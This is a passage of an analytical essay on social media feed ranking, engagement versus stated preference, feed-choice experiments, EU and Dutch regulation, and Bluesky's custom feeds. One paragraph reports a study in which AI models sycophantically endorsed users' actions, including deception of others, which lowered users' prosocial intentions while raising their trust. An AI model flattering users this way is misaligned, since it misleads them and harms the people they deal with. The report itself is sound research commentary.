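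But the experiment measured how much people used their apps, not which feed they preferred. Someone can love her feed and still want to spend half an hour less on it. She might be right to choose an engagement-maximising curator and set a time limit on it.

### How far to trust the answers

People may answer surveys as the person they would like to be. This is a strong concern for the feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants built, but a weaker one for the Twitter audit, whose participants still asked for attacks on their opponents. People trying to look good would have rejected those along with other hostile tweets. Rating some twenty tweets in half an hour may also have tired the participants. But the tweets from the two lists were mixed together, so careless answers would have affected both lists alike and would tend to hide a gap between them rather than create one.

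The time limits are harder to dismiss as an attempt to impress researchers, because participants had to live with them for weeks and an insincere limit would soon have become a nuisance. The participants who most wanted to cut their use at the start also benefited most from the tool, as we would expect if they were sincere.

A more serious problem is that the audit asked about tweets one at a time. A reader could say yes to each of ten tweets on the same subject and still find the feed dull. A tweet she would rather not see could also be useful to her, perhaps because she learns from it what her opponents believe. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that averaging ratings may miss how feeds work in practice, since one or two striking tweets may affect a reader more than all the others. Kim and colleagues' participants did think about the feed as a whole. Some of them included posts they personally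 disliked because the feed needed another point of view, and a curator that dropped every low-rated post would have removed those.

Asking people right away can also fail because their answers reflect the pleasure of the moment, as research on AI assistants shows. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than other people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made participants less inclined to act considerately towards others. Participants nevertheless rated those answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. These ratings were stated preferences, so asking for an opinion did not correct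 for the pleasure of being flattered. The audit asked people about tweets just as quickly, so their answers may have been hardly more considered than a like. If so, the gap between engagement and reflective preference could be larger than the audit found.

Enjoyment counts too, and these studies give some evidence of it. The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose made people a little happier as well as angrier. Paying people to use social media less improved their overall wellbeing score by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness or satisfaction with life. Time limits improved wellbeing even less, and that improvement could have been chance. A person can also overuse a platform and still be better off for having it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a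 year in total, and compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. Bursztyn and colleagues' results for TikTok are a reason to be wary of such totals, which can count the fear of being left out as a benefit.

The same brief suggests a way to separate enjoyment from compulsion. A feature is engaging if people who have tried it would want to allow themselves more time with it in future, and addictive if they use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. Both kinds of feature raise time spent, much as span and moreishness do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. None of these studies applied the test to a ranking program, which would mean asking people a day ahead whether they wanted their feed to use it.

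### Where the gap is widest

Political posts are the clearest case of people not endorsing what engages them, but the effect on a typical feed is small. If a quarter of a user's posts are political, the six-point difference in unwanted political tweets adds one or two unwanted posts in every hundred. For someone whose feed is all politics, it would add about six.

Those figures compare Twitter's ranking with a newest-first list, which is a weak baseline because it doesn't select posts for quality. People didn't actively want 35 percent of the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose. A curator that perfectly predicted people's answers about which tweets they wanted might replace nearly all of these. That is an upper limit for ranking by such answers, because a real curator would predict some of them wrongly.

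The form of engagement a curator counts also matters a lot. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, using the same nineteen values as the slider study. They compared how people ranked those values with how strongly each value featured in different sets of posts, and scored the match from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

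| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What X's ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The accounts people followed fitted their values reasonably well, with a score of 0.30 overall, so the ranking introduced the mismatch. People's likes and reposts also fitted their values, but their replies didn't, and the weights Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply far more than a like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the program then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested this directly, and their data on people's own engagement come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. A repeat of the study found a slight match between X's ranking and Republicans' values, but again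 a mismatch for Democrats.

If that explanation is right, a curator could close part of the gap while still ranking by engagement. It would count likes and reposts, give replies little weight, and not need to ask its users anything. But as with the value sliders, a closer match with people's values wouldn't guarantee a feed they enjoyed more.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, mostly undergraduates, how they felt after 1,445 social media sessions over a week. Exceeding their intended time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Participants also regretted sessions more at night and after using an app for work. They judged afterwards how far they had overrun, so a bad mood could have affected both that judgement and their reported regret. But earlier studies reviewed in the paper found a similar pattern, with people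 rarely regretting sending messages or posting, and often regretting scrolling through feeds and recommendations.

The gap between what engages people and what they endorse is therefore larger for time than for posts. People say they want most of the non-political posts that engage them, but between a sixth and a third of the time that Allcott and colleagues' participants spent was time they would not have chosen in advance. A curator that only swaps some posts for others would leave the larger part of the problem unsolved. It would also have to help people stop scrolling, and many who say their use is about right would have no reason to want that.

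## What people do when a service offers a choice of feed

Someone who regrets an hour of scrolling still has to make the effort to switch feeds. Thompson's axiom that convenience matters most implies that most people won't, even if a better feed is two taps away. The case for an open market depends on enough people switching. Services have offered choices of this kind for more than a decade, first for films and later for social media, although few of the options came close to a curator that serves users' welfare.

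### A switch on a film site

*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) describes an early direct test on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. In November 2014, the site added a control to its top bar that let users switch between several recommendation programs. It started each existing user on one of three programs, chosen at random, and showed them a short notice about the new control.

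The simplest program, shown to users as the Peasant, relied on average ratings and was labelled non-personalised. The Warrior looked for films with rating patterns like those of films the user had rated. The Wizard, the most advanced, inferred hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's ratings, much as Community Notes infers viewpoints. The Warrior and the Wizard had identical descriptions, so users could tell them apart only by trying them.

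Over five months, 748 of the 3,005 users (25 percent) switched at least once, and 539 (18 percent) ended up with a different program from the one they started on. The typical switcher made three changes, the first within ten minutes and the last within 18 hours. One user made 7,296 of the 11,423 recorded changes, so the total number of clicks on a control can be a very poor guide to how many people want it.

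People who compared the programs favoured the Wizard, with the Warrior close behind, and far fewer chose the Peasant. Their starting program had no measurable effect on their choice, but it mattered a great deal for people who didn't compare. The percentages in the paper imply that about 300 of the people who switched had started with the Peasant. If the three starting groups were about the same size, roughly 70 percent of the people who started with the Peasant never changed it, even though most people who compared the programs preferred another one.

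Some people who never switched barely used the site. Only 54.5 percent of non-switchers signed in again a week or more later, compared with 83.4 percent of switchers. Keen users may be more interested in settings, so Ekstrand and colleagues do not conclude that switching made people more loyal.

MovieLens users aren't much like people scrolling through TikTok. Half had held their accounts for more than four and a half years, and the typical user had rated 354 films, so they were used to working on their recommendations. 18 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate for social media. But the obscure labels gave people little reason to switch, and more might switch to a curator with a clear purpose.

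More importantly, all of the programs ranked films mainly by the rating they predicted the user would give, which is a stated preference, and none was designed to keep people on the site. The experiment therefore shows how many people use a switch, but not whether they would use it to leave an engagement-maximising curator.

It also suggests that people need to use a curator before they can judge it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, users shown single lists of ten films had no measurable preference between the two personalised programs, and less familiar films put them off. When users could switch between programs, more of them settled on the Wizard, which recommended the least popular films. A menu that showed only a quick preview of each curator might favour whichever looked familiar.

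### Trying a control without wanting a change

People may use a control once only out of curiosity. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that helps show how much use is curiosity. In the spring of 2023, 762 American adults spent one minute browsing a Twitter feed on topics they had picked. Some got a slider that filtered tweets by popularity, and others got an identical slider that only shuffled them. A third group got a button that only swapped the first two threads, and the rest had no control.

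| Control on the screen | People who had it | People who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Working slider | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

Almost as many people clicked the button that did nothing as used the working slider. A similar share of MovieLens users tried switching recommenders, so the 25 percent who tried it may be a poor measure of how many were unhappy with their recommendations. The 18 percent who ended up with a different recommender is a better measure.

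The study mainly tested whether control makes people happier with a feed even when the control is fake. In an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. If that effect were typical, high satisfaction among people who had picked their own curator would be very weak evidence that the curator was good, because people would also be more satisfied after picking a curator that merely shuffled posts.

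Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. The largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. People who used a slider, working or fake, probably felt slightly more in control and therefore slightly more satisfied. Having a slider did not make people happier if they left it alone. Follow-up experiments found the same small effect among 123 Twitter users browsing their own feeds, although people used the sliders in 60 to 67 percent of sessions.

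So a platform can't raise satisfaction much by adding a setting that does nothing, at least over one minute. Someone who has spent an evening building a feed might be more attached to it. The result also weakens one argument for menus, that people enjoy having options they never use. It doesn't affect Sugden's argument, because he values opportunities whether or not they make anyone feel better.

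### How a default keeps its users

MovieLens shows how a default can keep people who would have picked something else. Suppose 100 people use a network, and 60 would prefer the platform's feed if they tried both, while 40 would prefer a quieter one. Suppose also that a quarter of each group ever tries the feed they didn't start with.

| Feed everyone starts on | People who try the other feed | People who move to it | People on the quiet feed at the end |
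|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's feed | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet feed | 25 | 15 | 85 |

Among the same 100 people, with the same tastes, the quiet feed's share is 10 percent or 85 percent depending on which feed they start with. Even if all of them would prefer the quiet feed, only 25 would find that out when the platform's feed was the default. In practice, unhappy users are more likely to look for a switch, as the people with the Peasant were, so a default is somewhat weaker than in this example.

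Low take-up is therefore hard to interpret. If 3 percent of a platform's users use its chronological feed, some of the other 97 percent may like the default, but others may not know about the alternative or may think it isn't worth the trouble of finding. Some may have chosen it before the app switched them back.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a message about the chronological feed raised its use, some users hadn't known about it, and if a button on the main screen raised its use, some had found switching too much effort. The most informative test would start a random half of users on the chronological feed, with an obvious way to switch to the platform's ranking. If they switched within a day, they preferred that ranking, but if they stayed for months, inertia explained much of the default's apparent popularity.

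### Who uses the options on large platforms

Platforms could run these tests and may well have, but there is little public evidence on how many people switch feeds when given the choice. Mosseri claims that engagement can fall by half when people turn off Instagram's ranking, but that figure doesn't measure how many people turn it off.

The most familiar alternative is a tab that shows only posts from accounts the user follows. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people steer their recommendations, found that participants had become less likely to open such tabs because the main feed already included posts from those accounts. Several had started following people mainly to shape the main feed, and others deliberately lingered on posts to influence what they would see next. Counting visits to the following tab would not have shown that these people wanted a different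 feed.

As the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) explains in a complaint against Meta, Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, so that people's online behaviour doesn't determine what they see. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users change their choice at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible".

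In August 2025, the European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, was still trying to find out how often people switch to a feed without profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes a call for tender from that month in which the Commission sought outside experts to help answer this and other questions.

Surveys suggest there might be demand for a different kind of feed. In a poll that campaigners commissioned before the European elections of June 2024, 55 percent of EU residents were not comfortable with behavioural profiling, according to The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*. But people who dislike profiling may not like a feed without it. The MovieLens users who compared programs mostly chose ones they knew to be personalised, and the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* doubts that a completely non-personalised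 feed is much use. Someone might reject both the platform's feed and the legally required alternative, yet want a curator that personalises for a different goal.

Recent topic controls come slightly closer to that. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) gives their launch dates and features but no usage figures.

| Platform | Control | Launch | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
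| TikTok | Manage Topics | 2024, with smarter keyword filters in 2025 | Move sliders for subjects such as sport or dance, and filter out words and their synonyms |
| Instagram | Your Algorithm | December 2025 for Reels, June 2026 for the main feed and Explore | See the topics Instagram has inferred, and ask for more or less of each |
| Threads | Dear Algo | February 2026 | Post a public request for more or less of a subject |
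| Threads | Your Algo | June 2026 | Make the same request privately, for one, three or seven days |

MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026) reports that Instagram also began testing ways to adjust the feed in real time later in June. All these tools let people change the subjects in their feeds, but the company still decides what the ranking optimises for. A user who asks for more baseball can still get the baseball posts most likely to start an argument. Ammon News describes the controls as a way for platforms to increase engagement. They may also make people happier with their feeds, but using them doesn't show that people reject engagement ranking.

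Requests on Threads last only a short time, which suits someone who wants baseball during the playoffs. But someone who permanently wants less stressful news has to repeat the request at least 52 times a year. Few people are likely to keep doing this, since even Barua and colleagues' paid participants hardly ever updated preferences kept on a separate page.

### When the platform gets in the way

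A choice can take effort because the task is hard or because a company wants people to give up. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) accused Meta of deliberately making it hard to choose the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. The group said Meta hid these feeds behind a logo and that people who chose them lost direct access to features such as direct messages. Both apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened them, so a user who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice 3,650 times a year.

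On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of feed in place and make the option easy to access. Fabbri quotes the judges as saying that having to choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue", and reports their view that it infringes users' autonomy. The judges also rejected the idea that users who move between sections of the app are deliberately choosing to go back to profiling.

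The court had given Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late. The appeal court later suspended enforcement until the end of the year, and Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4 percent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta no longer disputed in that appeal that it had broken the law, but it planned to dispute this in separate proceedings.

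Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that the case was still open and that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders. Fabbri thinks that if Meta wins, it could bring back the design it uses in the rest of the EU.

The orders don't cover everything that might discourage people from using the other feed. The appeal court declined to consider the loss of features because Bits of Freedom had based no claim on it. The court also thought people would understand the small downward arrow on Instagram that leads to the other feed. That seems reasonable for people looking for a menu, but those who don't know another feed exists have little reason to tap the arrow.

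The ruling has created a natural experiment, because since January Meta has had to give users in the Netherlands a lasting, visible choice of feed that it doesn't have to offer elsewhere in the EU. If use of the unprofiled feed rose sharply in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, obstruction and effort were holding people back. If Dutch use hardly changed, satisfaction or ignorance would be better explanations. Meta is well placed to make the comparison, since Bits of Freedom noticed while testing the new design that the company regularly shows two versions of an interface to different groups to see which works best.

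Official audits are a poor substitute for such data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that auditors from the accounting firm EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and concluded that their feed options were directly and easily accessible. The Dutch court reached the opposite conclusion about much of both services. An inspector who knows a control exists can usually find it, so an inspector's success is weak evidence that ordinary users will find it too.

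Meta's design may not be unusual. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, complained in March that YouTube's option without profiling was also difficult to find. *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (Szymielewicz) makes the same criticism of most large platforms. These are accusations from campaigners, but they are a good reason not to assume that low take-up means users don't want the alternatives.

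### Laws that open the data but not the feed

The European rules give users a choice among feeds that the platform itself makes. Szymielewicz, of the Polish campaign group Panoptykon, notes that the Digital Services Act doesn't explicitly mention outside curators. She wants the EU to let users replace a dominant platform's ranking program with an independent one, and suggests the revision of its Digital Markets Act as one way to require this.

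The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2026. Social media companies must now let people in the state share their data, including their connections, posts, and reactions to other people's posts, with other services. They must also let third parties read a user's posts if the user agrees. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation.

An outside curator could learn a lot about someone's taste from her likes and replies. But it also needs other people's posts to rank, and under the Act a third party can access what a user has written only with that user's permission. The curator might therefore know exactly what she likes but have hardly any of her friends' posts to show her. The Act also explicitly allows companies to keep their ranking systems closed, and nothing in it requires them to display a feed ranked by someone else. It helps people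 who want to move to another network much more than those who want to stay and change curators.

The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) will replace parts of the Act on 1 July 2027. Companies will have to share data continuously and in real time, and users will be able to send only part of their data. The new text also requires a person's consent before her data can be shared as part of someone else's, which protects her privacy but leaves a curator with even less data. A substitute bill in March 2026 would have repealed the whole Act, but the version that passed kept it.

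Neither the European rules nor Utah's law has created the range of curators that supporters of middleware want. Utah's law may still help new networks compete, and the Dutch ruling should eventually show how many people will use a plain alternative when they can find it and keep it as their setting.

### People who turn the feed off

Some users block the feed instead of switching to another one. Feed blockers, such as the browser extension News Feed Eradicator, hide the stream of posts but leave messages, groups and events working. Using one on a site is an unusually clear sign that a person prefers no feed to that site's feed, because she keeps the rest of the network.

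People who block a platform's feed but keep using the platform are doing the unbundling that supporters of an open market describe. They show that at least some people stay in spite of the feed, but not how common this is. The number of blocker installations would miss people who would like a blocker but haven't heard of one or lack the knowledge or time to install it, and would include people who tried one only briefly. Somebody who prefers no feed to the platform's feed might also be happy with a good curator, or might just want to avoid distraction while working.

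Time limits give a better idea of how much demand depends on how a choice is offered. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set limits when the researchers encouraged them to, but few people use similar tools on their own phones. Someone who looked only at phone settings would therefore underestimate how many people want limits.

Other people use cruder methods. Twelve participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* said they had stopped using a platform, or switched to another, when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, found his feed full of AI, and stayed away until the AI content subsided. He was staying away to control his feed, but to the platform this would have looked much the same as losing interest in the app.

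## What Bluesky users have chosen from an open market in feeds

Bluesky is a network of short public posts, much like Twitter, and since 2023 it has let anyone publish a feed for others to use. A user whose feed fills up with AI videos can switch to another feed and keep their account and friends. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, call these custom feeds the first large-scale case of third-party middleware for recommending posts. Custom feeds are the closest thing to a live test of what users would choose, although Bluesky's own feed starts with several advantages.

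### How a custom feed works

When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends their account identifier to the curator's server, which returns an ordered list of posts for the app to display. Greenwood and Garg (2026) explain in *Paper Skygest* that Bluesky puts no conditions on that list. The curator therefore controls which posts are considered, how they are scored and the order in which they appear, while Bluesky runs the accounts and the interface. Because posts on Bluesky are public, curators avoid the problem Keller saw on Facebook, where curators might never see most of what a user's friends share.

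A user can pin feeds to the app's navigation bar and swipe between them. Bluesky supplies two of its own, a ranked feed called Discover and a chronological one called Following. In *A complete guide to Bluesky*, an unofficial manual last updated in August 2026, Suder (2024) tells readers who dislike Discover that they can remove it and make Following their main feed. A user can leave the default in a minute and keep all her friends, which is the unbundling that supporters of an open market ask for. But custom feeds sit side by side as tabs, so they also compete for each user's time, as the platforms do in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

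Bluesky's main app has no tool for building feeds. Most creators use outside services such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator. The typical feed collects posts that contain certain words or hashtags.

### Many feeds with few readers

Zhou and colleagues gathered data on 88,302 custom feeds in January 2026. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or opened a feed, so they used the number of people who had liked it as a proxy for its subscribers. Their figures imply roughly this distribution:

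| Likes | Feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44% |
| 1 to 10 | about 37,800 | 43% |
| 11 to 100 | about 9,900 | 11% |
| 101 to 1,000 | about 1,200 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

The paper reports a median of 3 subscribers per feed, apparently excluding feeds with none. The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total, and the researchers found 31.8 million open accounts, many of them dormant. Since one account can like several feeds, at most about 4 percent of those accounts had ever liked one.

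However, likes are a poor measure of use. The feed For You has a little over 50,000 likes, but more people than that load it in a single day. Other people like a feed and then ignore it. For 79 percent of the feeds, Zhou and colleagues found nobody who had liked both the feed and one of its recent posts.

A feed can succeed with few readers. Some of the 24 creators the researchers interviewed had started by making feeds for themselves, and those feeds had to satisfy only one person. Others served fans of a board game, children's illustrators or people in a scientific field. One described the work as being "the librarian behind the desk". Faris and Donovan wanted to hire thousands of librarians for similar work, but the feed creators do it unpaid.

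These feeds fit the modest version of the optimists' prediction, in which specialists serve needs that one big feed doesn't meet. They provide little evidence about whether people prefer welfare to engagement, because they are built around a subject rather than either of those goals. The popularity of a gardening feed, for example, mainly shows that people like gardening.

Bluesky's design may also contribute to the low numbers. Seven creators thought the company should do more to help people find feeds. One complained that the app's list of top feeds was "stuck in time" and showed new users the same feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds and how to set up their accounts. Many users may be unaware of custom feeds rather than rejecting them.

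Creators also know little about their readers. Discover can use clicks and views, but for a long time outside developers had only public signals such as likes. Bluesky recently began sending them detailed interaction data, which one creator said made "real recommendation work" possible. The developer of a popular feed-building tool would rather nobody collected such data, and fears that someone will use it for personalised advertising. Creators seldom get direct feedback because readers can't write to them through the feed, so a curator who wanted to know whether people were glad they had read something would have to ask them somewhere else.

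Readers can't be sure that a feed will stay the same. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could secretly buy a feed and use it to push an agenda. This weakens the case for choosing a curator once in a calm moment, because the choice protects users only while the curator keeps doing what they chose it for.

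### For You and the popularity of likes

For You is the most liked custom feed on Bluesky, and its developer did choose a goal for it. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows her what else they have liked recently. Spacecowboy, the pseudonymous developer, reported in April 2026 that about 72,000 people loaded it each day, averaging about 22 requests each, and some of them clearly do more than swipe past posts.

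Pessimists can point out that users, given a free choice, made a favourite of For You, a personalised feed that learns from their reactions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most popular feeds still reproduce the centralised, personalised kind. A fan quoted on For You's own website, *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, wanted a better version of Discover, the default feed, rather than a different kind of feed, and recommends For You as "basically the discover but way way better".

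But For You relies on likes and reposts, according to its website, and ignores much of what an engagement-maximising curator would use. It doesn't reward a post for starting an argument, whereas the code Twitter released in 2023 counted a reply far more than a like. If Epstein and colleagues are right about why people's replies fit their values so poorly, For You avoids one of the main ways a feed goes wrong.

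When a user presses "show less like this" on a post, the program also cuts her link to the people who liked it and gives their likes less weight in future. If the post was the political clip, she will also see fewer of the jokes and recipes that the clip's fans enjoy. The program does not learn from blocks, so someone who blocks every post on a subject will keep getting similar ones, whereas on X those blocks would count against similar posts.

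Spacecowboy uses these buttons to judge changes to the feed. In a test that ran for more than a month and ended in April 2026, one group of users got the existing program and another got a modified one.

| Button | Existing program | Modified program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show more" | 41,425 presses | 43,795 presses | +5.7% |
| "Show less" | 169,848 presses | 160,938 presses | −5.2% |

Spacecowboy announced this as a success, whereas a company that wanted only longer visits would have judged success by something else. People pressed "show less" about four times as often as "show more". Because a like has the same effect as "show more" and takes less effort, that ratio doesn't show that they disliked most of what they saw.

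The buttons still record quick reactions to single posts. A user could press "show less" twice in an evening, love everything else, and regret the whole evening the next day. Likes also depend partly on where a post appears, so a curator that learns from likes learns partly from the order of the posts. Greenwood and Garg found that users of their own feed were four times as likely to like the first post as one that never rose above fifth place, even though that feed orders posts by recency, not quality.

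For You therefore clearly belongs with neither the curators that serve users' welfare nor those that maximise engagement. It shows that a feed can become popular using only some engagement signals and without trying to maximise time spent. There seems to be no public evidence on whether its users are happier with how they spend their evenings than people who stay on Discover.

### MySky and its sliders

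MySky comes closest to the kind of curator that supporters of middleware hoped it would produce. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who also worked on the middleware report by Hogg and colleagues, introduced MySky after years of work on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Its stated aim is to offer at least one open feed that is designed for individual and public good and that people "actually *want* to use" (Stray, 2026, *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*).

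Stray's article *MySky* (September 2026), on the website of AT Protocol, the open standard behind Bluesky, describes how the feed works. The feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts on subjects she has shown interest in, and posts popular across the network. It scores each post on how likely she is to like, share or comment on it, and on how constructive it is. It combines the two scores, then limits how often the same author or subject appears. A panel shows her every step and lets her change the weights.

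The constructiveness score depends on the wording of the post. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), a sympathetic account, explains that the score builds on text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. It rises with reasoning, curiosity and respect, and falls with moral outrage, scapegoating and toxicity. An angry post can still score well. MySky's makers call this bridging, but it differs from Community Notes, which relies on approval from people who usually disagree. A respectful post that only one side approves of would do well on MySky but badly under the Community Notes method. MySky's makers hope eventually to consider who responds to a post as well as what it says.

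Engagement and constructiveness have equal weight by default, but their influence on the order of posts also depends on how widely each score varies. If engagement scores ran from 0 to 1 but constructiveness scores only from 0.4 to 0.6, engagement could change a post's total by up to 0.5 and constructiveness by only 0.1, so engagement would largely determine the order. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, they would matter about equally. Users can't tell from the slider setting which of these is the case.

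Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, announced in August that the feed had over 60,000 daily users. Little is known about why they came, so the figure doesn't show that 60,000 people chose constructive posts over engaging ones. Stray says that the team promoted the project, without saying how, and that the old name had led most people to think it was a feed about climate change. Some users may have come for climate posts, while others may have wanted a competent personalised feed, or liked the idea of sliders without ever using them.

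No public figure appears to exist for how many users change MySky's settings. Tech and Social Cohesion's article says that thousands of people are "curating their algorithmic feed" with MySky, but anyone who opens the feed without changing anything gets the default mix. MySky users may be keener than Barua and colleagues' paid participants, who hardly ever touched a separate settings page, but most of them probably don't adjust the panel regularly. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) notes the "tremendous power in default settings" on the big platforms, and the same applies to MySky.

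If most users do stay on the default, the result is still encouraging for people who want to build constructiveness into feeds. It would mean that tens of thousands of people a day will accept a feed that gives up some engagement for constructiveness, at least when the rest of the feed is good enough. That acceptance may be all a designer needs, though it is weaker than users choosing constructiveness themselves.

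MySky could test whether users want constructiveness or only tolerate it by starting a random half of its new users with the slider at zero and the other half at the present setting, and telling both groups plainly what the slider does. If many in the first group turned it up, they wanted constructiveness, and if many in the second turned it down, they had only been tolerating it. If hardly anyone in either group moved the slider, their settings would mostly reflect the default.

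### A small feed for research papers

Paper Skygest, which Greenwood and Garg built at Cornell Tech, shows users posts about academic papers from accounts they follow. It lists the newest posts first and does not predict engagement. A post qualifies if it contains either a link to a site that hosts papers or at least three keywords that suggest it is announcing a paper.

The researchers launched the feed in March 2025 with a post on Bluesky, and it grew by word of mouth. It averaged 1,029 users a day until mid-September, rising from 889 in April to 1,147 in August. Nobody paid users or assigned them to the feed, so their use of it is better evidence of choice than most experiments offer. They chose it because they wanted to keep up with research.

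Among the feed's users who got through their first five visits, when it displayed a research notice, about half hardly came back after the first week. The others were using it nearly as much sixteen weeks after they started as in their second week. However, Greenwood and Garg grouped people by their total use of the feed, so the heavy-use groups were bound to look fairly steady, because someone who quit early could hardly end up in one. About 810 people used the feed on at least five days in an average week, which is firmer evidence of retention.

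The feed can't have reached most of its possible audience. Greenwood and Garg cite an estimate of more than 300,000 academics on Bluesky, so perhaps one in 300 of them used the feed on an average day.

### What share of Bluesky these feeds reach

| Feed | How it ranks posts | Users per day | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| For You | Recent likes of people with similar likes | about 72,000 | April 2026 |
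| MySky | Predicted engagement and constructiveness, equally by default | over 60,000 | August 2026 |
| Paper Skygest | Newest first, research posts only | 1,029 | March to September 2025 |

Spacecowboy compares For You's audience with the roughly one million people who like something on Bluesky each day, which would give the feed a share of about 7 percent. bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) counted 1,102,317 active accounts on 24 October, which gives MySky between 5 and 6 percent. But many people read without liking or posting. A Ukrainian report, *Активна база користувачів Bluesky скорочується* (Сизов, 2026), cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that the mobile app had about 3 million daily users in July. Measured against that figure, each feed's share is only 2 percent or a little more.

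The audiences may overlap, because anyone can pin both feeds. The two operators may also count users differently. Someone who lands on For You for a second while swiping to another tab could count as one of its 72,000 users. Nobody has published data on how these users divide their time between feeds.

Subject to those cautions, For You and MySky are close in size. If people wanted only what engages them, a feed that gives half its weight to constructiveness should struggle to come close in size to a popular feed built on likes. But if people were eager for something better, far more of them should have left Discover, although many may not know that they can.

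### Feeds that offer less politics

The wish to see less politics turns up in all three feeds. MySky has a slider for politics, For You sells a filter for it, and a fan of Paper Skygest welcomed the feed because their home feed "had descended into full politics". Politics made up 53 percent of Bluesky's trending topics on the October day that bskycheck measured, though the American midterm elections, less than two weeks away, may have raised the share.

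This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, where ranking made political tweets in particular less welcome to users. The evidence from Bluesky is only suggestive, since builders may offer a filter that few people use. Still, the makers of two large feeds each decided that a politics filter was worth offering, and one thinks some people will pay for it. Such a filter also avoids the public-good problem that bridging has, because the user who chooses it gets the whole benefit.

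### What independent feeds earn

Writers on middleware have worried for years about how curators would support themselves, and the sums reported from Bluesky are small. Zhou and colleagues interviewed the creator of one of the network's largest news feeds, who estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising over the previous year. Advertisements made up about 2 percent of the feed's posts. The creator approved each one, let readers mute them all, and donated about half the money to other developers.

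Those advertisements came through Graze, the feed-building company, which runs a marketplace where creators set their own prices. On its sales page, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, Graze promises that curators can start earning "from day one" and reports 6,500 feeds and 13 million users. According to Сизов's report, 10.4 million people used Bluesky's mobile app in June 2026, so Graze's 13 million probably includes people who are no longer active.

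Creators disagree about taking such money. Some object to earning from artwork that other people made. One pointed out that if a feed only matches hashtags, anybody can copy it and leave out the advertisements. This competition should limit advertising in simple feeds, but it also limits what they earn.

So far there is little sign of the race for attention that advertising might cause. Most creators in the study only glanced at usage figures, and one said, "I'm not trying to optimize for growth." They can take that attitude because feeds are their hobby, but the same indifference to money leaves the services their feeds depend on fragile. The developer of one widely used tool had about 150 sponsors and had once received $1,000 from Bluesky, but donations no longer covered the cost of the servers. In March 2026 the developer of SkyFeed, which still hosted more feeds than any other service,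 announced that the service was struggling. Graze then joined SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator, its direct competitors, in an appeal for support.

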